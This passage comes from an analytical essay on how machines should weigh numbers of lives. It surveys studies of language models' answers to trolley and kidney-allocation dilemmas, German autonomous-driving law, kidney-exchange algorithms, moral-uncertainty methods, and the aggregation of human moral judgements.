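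Researchers also have to decide how to count a refusal. Himmelreich puts refusals in a separate category. Singh and colleagues count them as choosing whatever happens if nobody acts, reasoning that inaction has foreseeable consequences. A model that declines to answer the switch case therefore counts as letting five people die. The choice of method makes little difference for nine of their ten models, which refused less than 2.6% of prompts, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19%. Someone who relies on a machine for a decision has good reason to treat a refusal as inaction, but a refusal is poor evidence of how the machine weighs lives.

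Newer models' verdicts change less when a question is reworded. In Madur's test, all five models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. But Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, found a weakness that ordinary paraphrases don't reveal. They gave 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, 14 dilemmas and asked either whether someone "should" do something or whether they "should not". Small models endorsed the action 24% of the time when asked the "should" version. When asked the "should not" version, they rejected the prohibition 77% of the time, which the researchers' simple scoring counts as endorsing the action. Commercial models were mostly steadier, but agreement between models fell from 73% to 59%. The simple scoring exaggerates the problem, since it overcounted endorsements by 38% when the researchers checked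 it against human readers.

When older models were given Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages, the same model's preferences also varied with the language, and some models, including Llama 3, preferred to save the smaller group.

### When models deliberate in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when models discuss a dilemma with each other, using six models that included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model talked for six rounds, tried to reach agreement, and then gave private final ratings.

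Groups of models were more accepting than single models of harming one person for the greater good in "personal" dilemmas, where the harm is direct, as in the push dilemma. Deliberation multiplied the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 1.8. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 shifted most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch dilemma. Averaging the ratings of identical copies would have given roughly the solo rating, so the shift must come from the group setting.

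Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues propose that, depending on the model, groups of models either give less weight to moral norms or become more impartial between people. Their evidence for impartiality is inconsistent. They report that groups scored higher on impartial concern for everyone's good, but their published table shows lower scores for five of the six models and greater willingness to cause harm for five. If the signs in the table are reversed, impartiality rose as reported, but most groups became less willing to cause harm, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which does not seem utilitarian.

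### Choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026, presented at FAccT) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people's answers to the same questions in earlier studies. As in the life-jacket study, only one person can be saved, and the closest feature to the number of lives is the number of dependents. When patients differed only in their number of dependents, people tended to choose the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers.

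Models and people differed more when patients' features conflicted. People generally gave age more weight than drinking habits, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to a priority rule, which it resembles. However, an additive rule that gave 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health would also choose the younger patient every time.

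The models seldom expressed indecision. They almost never chose to flip a coin, an option people used much more often, and rewording it as "both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models. The models were also very consistent. Across the 14 basic questions, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for each model was between 0.2% and 6%.

This last comparison is partly unfair, because the 17% reflects disagreement between people, and one person who answered the same question sixty times might be as consistent as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the spread of human opinion. That is a substantial moral claim. A model that met this standard would choose differently between similar pairs of patients on different days, in proportion to how much people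 disagree.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of decisions before training and 77% after, about the same as a simple decision tree. In a version that allowed coin flips, the trained models learned to use them, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

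### Training on an explicit utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give a model a utility function directly. They trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each of a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. The "rational" version learned from choices that maximise a player's own expected payoff. The "moral" version learned from choices that maximise

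U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff) + κ × (own payoff if the other player acted the same way)

with κ = 0.5. The second term is a version of Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. Neither function mentions numbers of lives.

Lu and colleagues then tested both versions, and the original GPT-4o, on car dilemmas from Bonnefon and colleagues. The models often refused to answer at first, so the researchers added a note explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical and used for research. All three models then said in every session that the car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, an answer that 74% to 79% of people gave. The extra training cannot explain this result, since the original GPT-4o gave the same answer without it.

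The model versions gave different ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they would be to buy each type of car. In each scenario, the buyer is in the car with either a family member or a coworker, and twenty pedestrians are in its path.

| Respondent | Life-saving car, with family | Life-saving car, with coworker | Protective car, with family | Protective car, with coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
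| People | 27 | 36.5 | 46 | 41 |
| Original GPT-4o | 66 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
| Rational version | 20 | 87.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral version | 66 | 67 | 7 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the rational version's answers as consistent with self-interest under changing stakes. But the buyer would die in the life-saving car in both scenarios, so a buyer who cared only about their own payoff would have no reason to distinguish family from coworkers. That buyer would also have a strong reason to want the protective car, which this version rated close to zero. This version's average of 20 is also misleading, because its standard deviation of 40.1 is exactly what 40 answers of 100 and 160 answers of 0 would produce. Training clearly changed the model's answers, but the utility function used in training does not predict them.

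### Whether a consistent pattern shows a rule

Singh and colleagues describe their results as a behavioural profile rather than direct evidence of a moral hierarchy inside the model. This caution seems right, even for models that always give the same answer.

Different rules can produce the same verdict. In Madur's test, GPT-5.5 labelled its answer to the switch case utilitarian and mentioned minimising the loss of life. But it added that this case does not treat the lone worker as a mere tool as directly as some other trolley cases do. A rule that only counts lives ignores that distinction, and a model that relied on the distinction might well refuse to push someone in front of the trolley. A model's explanation can't establish which rule it followed. When Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of responses, 13% contained reasoning that contradicted the model's decision.

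A model may also have memorised the usual answer, since the trolley problem appears in many textbooks and articles. Madur warns that agreement on the familiar cases may reflect this. Takemoto's generated dilemmas are less vulnerable, because few of them can have appeared anywhere before. GPT-4o-mini may simply have favoured the word "Yes". It endorsed pulling the lever in almost every version of Himmelreich's switch test, but it also answered "Yes" when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

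A model's choices between described outcomes may also fail to predict how it behaves on a task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness or 60 giant pandas from dying. The researchers then made a model's success at a separate task determine outcomes it had ranked high or low, and they report a gap between the fitted utilities and the model's behaviour.

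A proposed rule is more credible if it predicts a model's answers to new dilemmas with unfamiliar wording, reordered options and different group sizes. For someone deciding whether to let a model control a car, it may be enough that the rule predicts the model's answers, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it. But they would have to keep testing the model after the car was on the road, since GPT-4o's answers to the same question changed within nine days.

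## Procedures that fix the role of numbers in advance

Researchers can find out how a language model treats numbers of lives only after it has been trained. A designer can also decide how numbers count in advance, using a procedure based on law, argument or the structure of the program. Germany has tried to do this for self-driving cars through legislation. An algorithm for kidney exchange does it by ranking the number of transplants above everything that people were surveyed about. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty suggest that a machine could combine the verdicts of several moral theories instead of the opinions of many people.

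### Germany's ethics commission

In September 2016, a commission of fourteen lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others began to draft ethical rules for Germany's transport ministry. Its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced twenty rules, three of which deal with accidents that a car cannot avoid:

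- Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. It holds that these depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise them, or to program them in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. The next sentence reads: "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." The rule ends by forbidding those who take part in creating the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who do not.

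Rule 9 seems to forbid counting lives and then to allow it. In the running case, a car programmed to reduce the number of injuries would swerve and kill two people to save three, which looks very much like offsetting victims.

Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, criticise the commission for being specific where hardly anyone would disagree, as on age and gender, and inconclusive on the contested questions. They find the inconclusiveness understandable, since a definite answer would have required some members to endorse a position they opposed. They propose that the public judge short scenarios and a program extract rules from the answers, so the role of numbers would again depend on a survey.

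The commission's explanation of rule 9 depends on when someone makes the decision. It begins with a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. On the commission's reading, the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as mere instruments. The people who would die in that case are already identifiable, whereas nobody knows who will be in an accident when an engineer writes a car's software. A program that minimises the number of victims could then be in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

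The argument works well if people are equally likely to end up in any position. Someone equally likely to be any of the five pedestrians in the running case has a 60% chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 40% chance if it swerves, so they have good reason to want a car that swerves. Similar reasoning counts against Leben's maximin rule.

But the commission adds the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally, and a rule that counts lives probably doesn't meet it. A car might face dilemmas in which it must hit either someone who always walks alone or three friends who always walk together. If the car always stays on course, and chance determines who is in its path, each of the four has a 50% chance of dying. If the car counts lives, the lone walker always dies and the friends never do. The lone walker has no self-interested reason to agree to this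 rule in advance.

A defender could reply that such dilemmas are very rare, and that the lone walker still benefits from self-driving cars because they prevent ordinary accidents. That may well be true, but a car that never counted lives could prevent the same accidents, so the reply supports having self-driving cars without showing that they should count lives.

The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It regards any killing by an autonomous vehicle as wrong. This is hard to reconcile with permitting general programming that minimises victims, because the car does in an emergency whatever its programmers decided earlier. A swerve that results from that programming also kills two particular people.

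Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish whether an act is wrong from whether anyone is to blame for it. Under rule 8, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. The commission similarly compares collision software to an airbag. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, that is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected. A manufacturer might then be allowed to install software that minimises deaths, although any deaths the software caused would still be wrongs. This position is coherent, but the commission does not state it explicitly, and it does little to help an engineer decide what to install.

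The commission found it reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people when several are "already imminently threatened", but its members could not reach a consensus on such cases and recommended further study. It is unclear whether the running case is one of them, because the three people on red are in the car's path, while the two on green are in danger only if the car turns. The car should swerve if everyone it could hit counts as already threatened, but if only the people in its path do, swerving would sacrifice two people who were safe.

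The rules are no clearer about passengers. The commission does not require drivers or users to give up their lives for others, but it also says that they must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A later explanation of the guidelines, quoted by Awad and colleagues, rules out software that unconditionally saves the driver but adds that the driver's well-being "cannot be put last, either". A manufacturer facing the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described could not tell from these statements what to do.

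Like any choice rule, this procedure takes a description of an accident as input, but it often does not select an option. Its rules exclude some reasons for choosing, such as a victim's age, and may leave several options open.

### What German law requires

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed a law on autonomous driving on 20 May 2021. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system. In translation, the system must meet three conditions:

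- (a) It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- (b) If harm to one or another of several different legally protected interests is unavoidable, it takes their importance into account, and the protection of human life has the highest priority.
- (c) If it is unavoidable that one human life or another will be endangered, it provides for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

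The last condition reads "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" in German and does not mention the number of people in danger. Condition (b) closely follows the commission's rule 7, and condition (c) follows the first part of rule 9, but the law omits the ban on offsetting victims and the sentence about reducing the number of injuries.

In the explanatory notes to its bill for the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German federal government (Bundesregierung) argues that any attempt to regulate individual dilemmas would leave gaps. It therefore preferred an abstract rule that limits how manufacturers set their software's parameters. The notes give age, gender, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics.

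As worded, the clause appears to permit the life-counting rule, because it ignores who the people are. Condition (a) even somewhat supports that rule, if killing two people does less harm than killing three. A car that always stayed on course would also satisfy condition (c), though a critic could say that it is not designed to reduce harm. The law-first rule might be acceptable too, because crossing on red is something a person does and not obviously a personal characteristic. The three rules give different answers in the running case, and the clause does not clearly exclude any of them.

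German law does not allow a car to weight lives by personal characteristics. A car using the additive rules that Noothigattu and colleagues learned from Moral Machine data would plainly do so, because those rules give separate weights to elderly people, doctors and criminals. The law sets the weight of age and gender at zero, however strongly the public feels about them, but largely leaves it to the manufacturer to decide how much the number of people counts.

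A court could still narrow that freedom. According to the Bundesregierung's notes, any statute that deals with dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantee of human dignity and the right to life, the provisions behind the objection to sacrificing innocent people. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) raises the concern that letting algorithms decide about life and death could look like approval of the idea that lives differ in value. This concern seems weaker when an algorithm only counts people, since each person counts once. But the constitutional argument also holds that nobody may be used merely as a means of saving others, and this applies just as much to an algorithm that only counts.

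The clause still has its 2021 wording. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) proposed only one change to section 1e, which lets a vehicle qualify with a European type approval instead of a German operating permit. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 without altering this part, and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, approved it on 8 May. The permit is one of several conditions, all of which a vehicle must meet, so on the wording of the act, a car with European approval must still comply with the clause on unavoidable harm. A later bill to reduce bureaucracy, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), amends other parts of the Road Traffic Act but not section 1e.

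The clause, which applies to vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area, has had little practical effect so far. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), in *Autonomes Fahren*, reported in May that manufacturers had not yet introduced such vehicles on a significant scale, although many German cities were testing them for public transport. Manufacturers must formally declare that their vehicles meet the technical requirements, but there has been little chance to observe how the vehicles treat the number of people at risk.

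### Counting transplants first

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors so each patient receives a compatible kidney. Each pair can take part in only one swap, and an algorithm decides which swaps go ahead.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give numbers and survey answers separate jobs. Their algorithm has two steps:

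1. It finds the largest number of transplants that any plan can achieve.
2. Among the plans that achieve this number, it picks the one whose recipients have the highest total weight.

The weights come from 289 participants, who compared pairs of patients and said who should get a kidney. The patients belonged to eight types, made by combining two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of general health. Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people choose type i over type j is

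P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

where wᵢ is the weight of type i. This is the logistic formula in another form, with each weight equal to e raised to the power of the type's score.

In a made-up example, six patients have incompatible donors. Patients A and B belong to a type with weight 1, C and D to a type with weight 0.4, E to one with weight 0.8, and F to one with weight 0.1. Three swaps are possible, and B is in all of them, so only one can go ahead.

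| Plan | Who gets a kidney | Transplants | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way swap | A and B | 2 | 2.0 |
| Three-way swap with C and D | B, C and D | 3 | 1.8 |
| Three-way swap with E and F | B, E and F | 3 | 1.9 |

The algorithm discards the two-way swap because it produces only two transplants. It then chooses the swap with E and F, which wins on total weight by 1.9 to 1.8. If it had simply maximised total weight, it would have chosen the two-way swap, and one fewer patient would have received a kidney. The algorithm therefore follows a priority rule that puts the number of transplants first and uses an additive rule to break ties.

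A car could use the same design. In the running case, it would swerve because that saves more people, without using the survey. But in most Moral Machine dilemmas the groups are equal in size, so the surveyed weights would determine the choice. Tie-breakers based on age would also violate the German clause.

The participants compared one patient with another, so their answers don't show whether they would give up a transplant to help a patient they favour. Freedman and colleagues decided that question themselves by designing the algorithm to maximise the number of transplants and use the weights only to break ties. Their choice is easy to defend when a plan with more transplants saves more lives, but it can disadvantage patients who are compatible with very few donors. A plan that includes one of these patients may produce fewer transplants overall, and the algorithm would then reject it,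 however long the patient had been waiting. The algorithm also counts a transplant that adds two years of life the same as one that adds twenty, unless there is a tie to break and the weights happen to reflect the difference.

### Why a probability is not a social value

A weight describes how often people choose one type of patient over another, but the second step adds up weights as if they measured how valuable it is to treat each patient. If 99% of people would choose the slightly healthier of two types, its weight is 99 times as large as the other's, even if everyone thinks the difference is trivial. If people split evenly, the two weights are equal, even if everyone feels very strongly about their choice.

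This can change who gets a kidney. Scoring each type by the logarithm of its weight would fit the survey answers equally well, because the logistic formula produces exactly the same probabilities from those logarithms. The table compares the two scores for the three-way swaps. Patient B is in both swaps and B's weight has a logarithm of 0, so B makes no difference.

| Plan | Sum of weights, without B | Sum of logarithms |
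|---|---|---|
| Swap with C and D | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | −0.92 − 0.92 = −1.83 |
| Swap with E and F | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | −0.22 − 2.30 = −2.53 |

The weights favour E and F, while the logarithms favour C and D. More comparisons between single patients could not show which scale is right, because both scales predict the same answers. Researchers would have to ask people whether they would rather treat C and D or E and F.

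The objection may matter less in practice. In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the weights significantly changed which types of patient received kidneys, but that their exact values mattered little beyond how they ranked the types. An exchange that used only the ranking would still need a way to decide cases like this one, where one plan includes both the higher-ranked patient and the lower-ranked one. Because the count is fixed, a badly scaled weight can send a kidney to the wrong patient but cannot reduce the number of transplants.

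### Weighing theories instead of people

A designer who reads moral philosophy may end up unsure which theory is right. Programming the car with only the most plausible theory seems reckless if the car's choice would be a grave wrong under another theory that the designer thinks is 40% likely to be true.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people should treat uncertainty about morality much as they treat uncertainty about facts. They use "choiceworthiness" for how strong the reasons are, according to a theory, in favour of an option. If Cᵢ(x) is the choiceworthiness of option x according to theory i, and pᵢ is the decision-maker's confidence in that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of x is

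E(x) = p₁C₁(x) + p₂C₂(x) + … + p_nC_n(x)

and the best option is the one for which this is highest. Bhargava and Kim discuss this kind of approach for self-driving cars in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017). The sum runs over theories, so it is different both from counting lives and from adding up judges' opinions, although a theory inside it may count lives.

Suppose that the designer of the car in the running case has 60% confidence in a utilitarian theory and 40% in a theory based on the law. The utilitarian theory subtracts one point for each death, so staying scores −3 and swerving scores −2. According to the legal theory, killing people who are crossing legally is a serious wrong, and hitting people who walked out on red is not, if the car has no way to spare everyone. It gives 0 to staying and −k to swerving. The expected choiceworthiness is then

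staying: 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 0 = −1.8

swerving: 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−k) = −1.2 − 0.4k

and the car should swerve if k is less than 1.5.

| Value of k | Staying | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −1.6 | Swerve and kill the two |
| 4 | −1.8 | −2.8 | Stay and kill the three |
| 100 | −1.8 | −41.2 | Stay and kill the three |

Neither theory determines k, the number of deaths on the utilitarian scale that are as bad as one violation on the legal scale. As with people's utilities, multiplying all the legal theory's scores by 4 changes none of its verdicts, so the designer has to choose k. If k is 100, the car stays on course even when the designer is 99% confident in the utilitarian theory.

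Constraints make this worse. If a theory forbids an act however many lives it would save, the natural way to represent the prohibition is an infinitely negative score. Even the slightest confidence in that theory then determines the car's choice, which philosophers call the problem of fanaticism. A large but finite negative score avoids this problem, but enough lives would then outweigh the prohibition, as in any additive rule.

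### Voting among theories

One remedy is to hold a vote among the theories instead of comparing their scores. In *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016), MacAskill gives each theory votes in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, and recommends the Borda rule for theories that only rank the options. In the running case, swerving wins by 60% to 40%, and the designer no longer needs a value for k.

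However, the result of the vote depends on which options are on the ballot. Suppose the car could also take a third course that would kill four people crossing on red. The utilitarian theory ranks this option last. The legal theory, if it uses numbers to break ties, ranks it below staying but above swerving. The Borda rule gives two points for first place and one for second.

| Option | Points from the utilitarian theory | Points from the legal theory | Total |
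|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, killing two on green | 0.6 × 2 | 0.4 × 0 | 1.2 |
| Stay, killing three on red | 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 × 2 | 1.4 |
| Third course, killing four on red | 0.6 × 0 | 0.4 × 1 | 0.4 |

Staying now wins. The third course is worse than staying under both theories, so neither would ever recommend it, but adding it changes who dies. This would be a serious problem in a real car, because its software might consider hundreds of slightly different paths, and the result could depend on how many similar ones it happened to list.

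The result of a vote also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If thirty people were crossing on red instead of three, the two-option vote would still be 60% to 40%. If the confidences were reversed, the car would let thirty people, or even three hundred, die to spare two who were crossing legally.

When theories measure how much better one option is than another but have no common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance. The designer must choose which options to measure the variance over. If they are only the two options in the running case, each theory's gap between them becomes the same size, and the procedure picks the option ranked higher by the more plausible theory, as a vote would.

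If the designer measures the spread over a range of dilemmas, stakes can matter again. A simplified version divides each theory's gap between two options by its average gap in that range. Suppose the average is two lives for the utilitarian theory and k for the legal theory. The running case has a utilitarian gap of one life and a legal gap of k, which become 1/2 and 1. Weighted by confidence, swerving scores 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 and staying scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the car stays. With thirty people on red, the utilitarian gap is 28 lives, the score for swerving rises to 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, and the car swerves.

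This is an improvement, because k cancels out and large numbers can still outweigh the law. But if the average gap in the chosen range were one life instead of two, the case for swerving in the running example would be 0.6, and the car would swerve. A designer could therefore change the verdict by adding more lopsided dilemmas to the range, without changing any moral theory or anyone's confidence in it.

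### Moral uncertainty in learning agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested these ideas on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Each moral theory supplies its own reward, and the agent has to act on several at once. Ecoffet and Lehman compared two methods for doing this by training agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem.

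"Nash voting" gives each theory a budget of votes in proportion to the agent's confidence in it, and training determines how each theory's votes are distributed over a series of decisions. In the standard trolley case, the agent followed the more plausible theory however many people were on the track. The other method, "variance voting", rescales each theory's scores by their spread, and with it the number of people did affect what the agent did.

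Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that moral uncertainty can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following a single theory. Their experiments in small environments show that the methods can run and where they go wrong, but not that either method would be safe in traffic. They also wrote the rewards themselves, so each agent knew exactly what every theory valued in every situation. A car's designer would have to work out those values for accidents that philosophers have not discussed.

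These methods also do not specify where the confidences should come from. If the designer took them from a poll in which 60% of people were utilitarians and 40% favoured the legal theory, the formula for expected choiceworthiness would give the same result as averaging those people's scores. However, the formula would treat the share of people who hold a theory as the probability that the theory is true.

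## Whether pooled judgements can justify a rule for machines

The popularity of a moral view is not obviously evidence that the view is true, so anyone who wants to program a car from a survey needs an argument for doing so. Supporters of aggregation do have one, and in outline it runs like this:

1. No ethical theory has won general agreement.
2. Machines such as self-driving cars will have to make moral decisions anyway.
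3. Researchers can measure what people judge to be right in those decisions.
4. Combining people's judgements is fair to them, or cancels out their individual mistakes.
5. So machines should follow the combined rule.

In their introduction, Noothigattu and colleagues call the lack of agreed principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and propose to get around it "by aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas". In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues respond to the worry that a machine trained on human judgements can never be morally better than humans. They suggest that a combined system might be better than any individual, since one person's "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" may be "washed out in the aggregate".

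### Disagreement about theories

Self-driving cars shouldn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on a fundamental theory, but philosophers who disagree about theories can still agree about cases. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, compare what utilitarianism, Kantianism and a contractualism based on Rawls's veil of ignorance imply for self-driving cars. All three reject gender as a reason to save one person over another, so a designer could settle that question without a survey. Savulescu and colleagues would have the designer ignore the public's preference for saving women, however strong it is.

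The theories agree less about numbers. Utilitarianism favours the larger group, while a strict Kantian might toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues read contractualism as favouring the larger group too, because people behind the veil of ignorance would have a better chance of surviving under that rule. But Leben's car follows a different contractualist rule, maximin, which can favour the smaller group.

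As an alternative to voting, Conitzer and colleagues mention building in only the values that everyone shares. For the number of lives at stake, this would produce a very short rule: the car would save the larger group when the groups differ in nothing else, as almost everyone does. In the running case, where the larger group is crossing on red, people disagree, so the rule would give no answer. Pooling judgements is therefore most tempting in cases like this, where there is no consensus.

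### Whether the car has to choose

A car with failed brakes will hit somebody whatever its designer thinks about ethics, so in one sense a choice is unavoidable. But Jaques (2019) argues in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that researchers have asked about the wrong choice. Someone who answers a dilemma is judging one accident, while the designer is choosing a rule for every car on the road. Because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", Jaques argues, the designer should ask what kind of world that rule would create.

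Jaques imagines a supermarket car park in which every car swerves away from children and towards the elderly. Children could run about safely, but old people could hardly go shopping. If cars always swerved onto the sidewalk to spare people in the street, it would make sense for everyone to walk in the street. Jaques says that a rule under which cars hit people for crossing on red amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking.

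The car park example is exaggerated, because brakes rarely fail and a rule for such emergencies would hardly change the risk of a shopping trip. The objection about jaywalking is also weaker when someone will die either way, since a rule can break a tie without punishing anyone. But the general point seems right. Two dilemmas in a session don't show a visitor who would bear the extra risk over many years if every car counted lives. Jaques does not apply this test to the life-counting rule. That rule would put more of the risk on people who usually walk alone, and it is unclear whether respondents would accept that if asked.

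Jaques also wants designers to consider more than the two options respondents saw. A city can add guardrails, crossings and better sightlines so that fewer cars encounter pedestrians they cannot avoid. For the accidents that remain, Jaques suggests that the right rule may leave the outcome to chance. But a lottery is also a policy, and in the running case a coin toss would kill 2.5 people on average, while a rule that counts lives would kill two. Someone therefore still has to choose a policy, but from more options than respondents had.

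### People who change their answers

To combine people's judgements, researchers have to know what those judgements are, and most surveys ask each question only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

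In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people almost never changed their answers to the three easy comparisons. On the three controversial ones, between 12% and 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Only five participants answered all six comparisons consistently.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual choice, because they took longer over those answers. In one comparison, they averaged 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 seconds for the rest. People were also less consistent when a model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for anyone fitting a rule, because close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another.

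Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, and models of two different people did so for about 73%. The true gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably larger than seven points, because the within-person comparison used less reliable models. Those models were each trained on one session, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. The within-person figure was only about 89% even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed priority rule perfectly.

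*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with many more people, reached similar results. Its 404 participants each completed three to five sessions. On average, they answered inconsistently 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when more features conflicted. The models fitted to a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. A neural network trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both measures.

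None of these comparisons involved saving more people, since each involved only one kidney. The nearest evidence is earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, described by Boerstler and colleagues, in which between 8% and 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice some people to save others. The kidney studies suggest that a preference for saving five lives over one would be stable when nothing else differs, and less stable when the five are breaking the law.

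Aggregation can absorb some of this wavering. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, 52.9% of all answers favoured Patient A. Suppose that everyone gave their usual answer 86.4% of the time, which was the average. Then the share of people who usually favour A, call it T, satisfies

0.529 = 0.864 × T + 0.136 × (1 − T)

and T is 54%. Random wavering pulls the result towards an even split, but it doesn't change which side has the majority. Boerstler and colleagues say the instability makes it hard to be certain that A is the group's choice. The size of the sample seems a bigger problem, since a share estimated from 52 people has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

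Averaging helps less when people change their minds for a reason. In Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney patients, one participant first said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then decided that they did, as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. That looks like moral reasoning, and it would be odd to average the old answer with the new one.

The larger study shows how hard it is to tell such changes from noise. The more consistent participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants might have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of their views, or they might have been working out what they thought, which would favour the later answers. The choices alone fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend asking people for their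 reasons as well.

### When mistakes cancel

The hope that mistakes will wash out has a well-known mathematical basis in the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each of N judges picks it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. For an odd number of judges, the majority is right with probability

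P = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from N. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as judges join. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0, and a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

The judges' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Each judge might have a 70% chance of being right in three quarters of dilemmas, but only a 30% chance in the rest, where a prejudice or a misleading picture affects everybody. Each would still be right 60% of the time overall.

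| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Right 60% of the time, with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |
| A million | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 75% |

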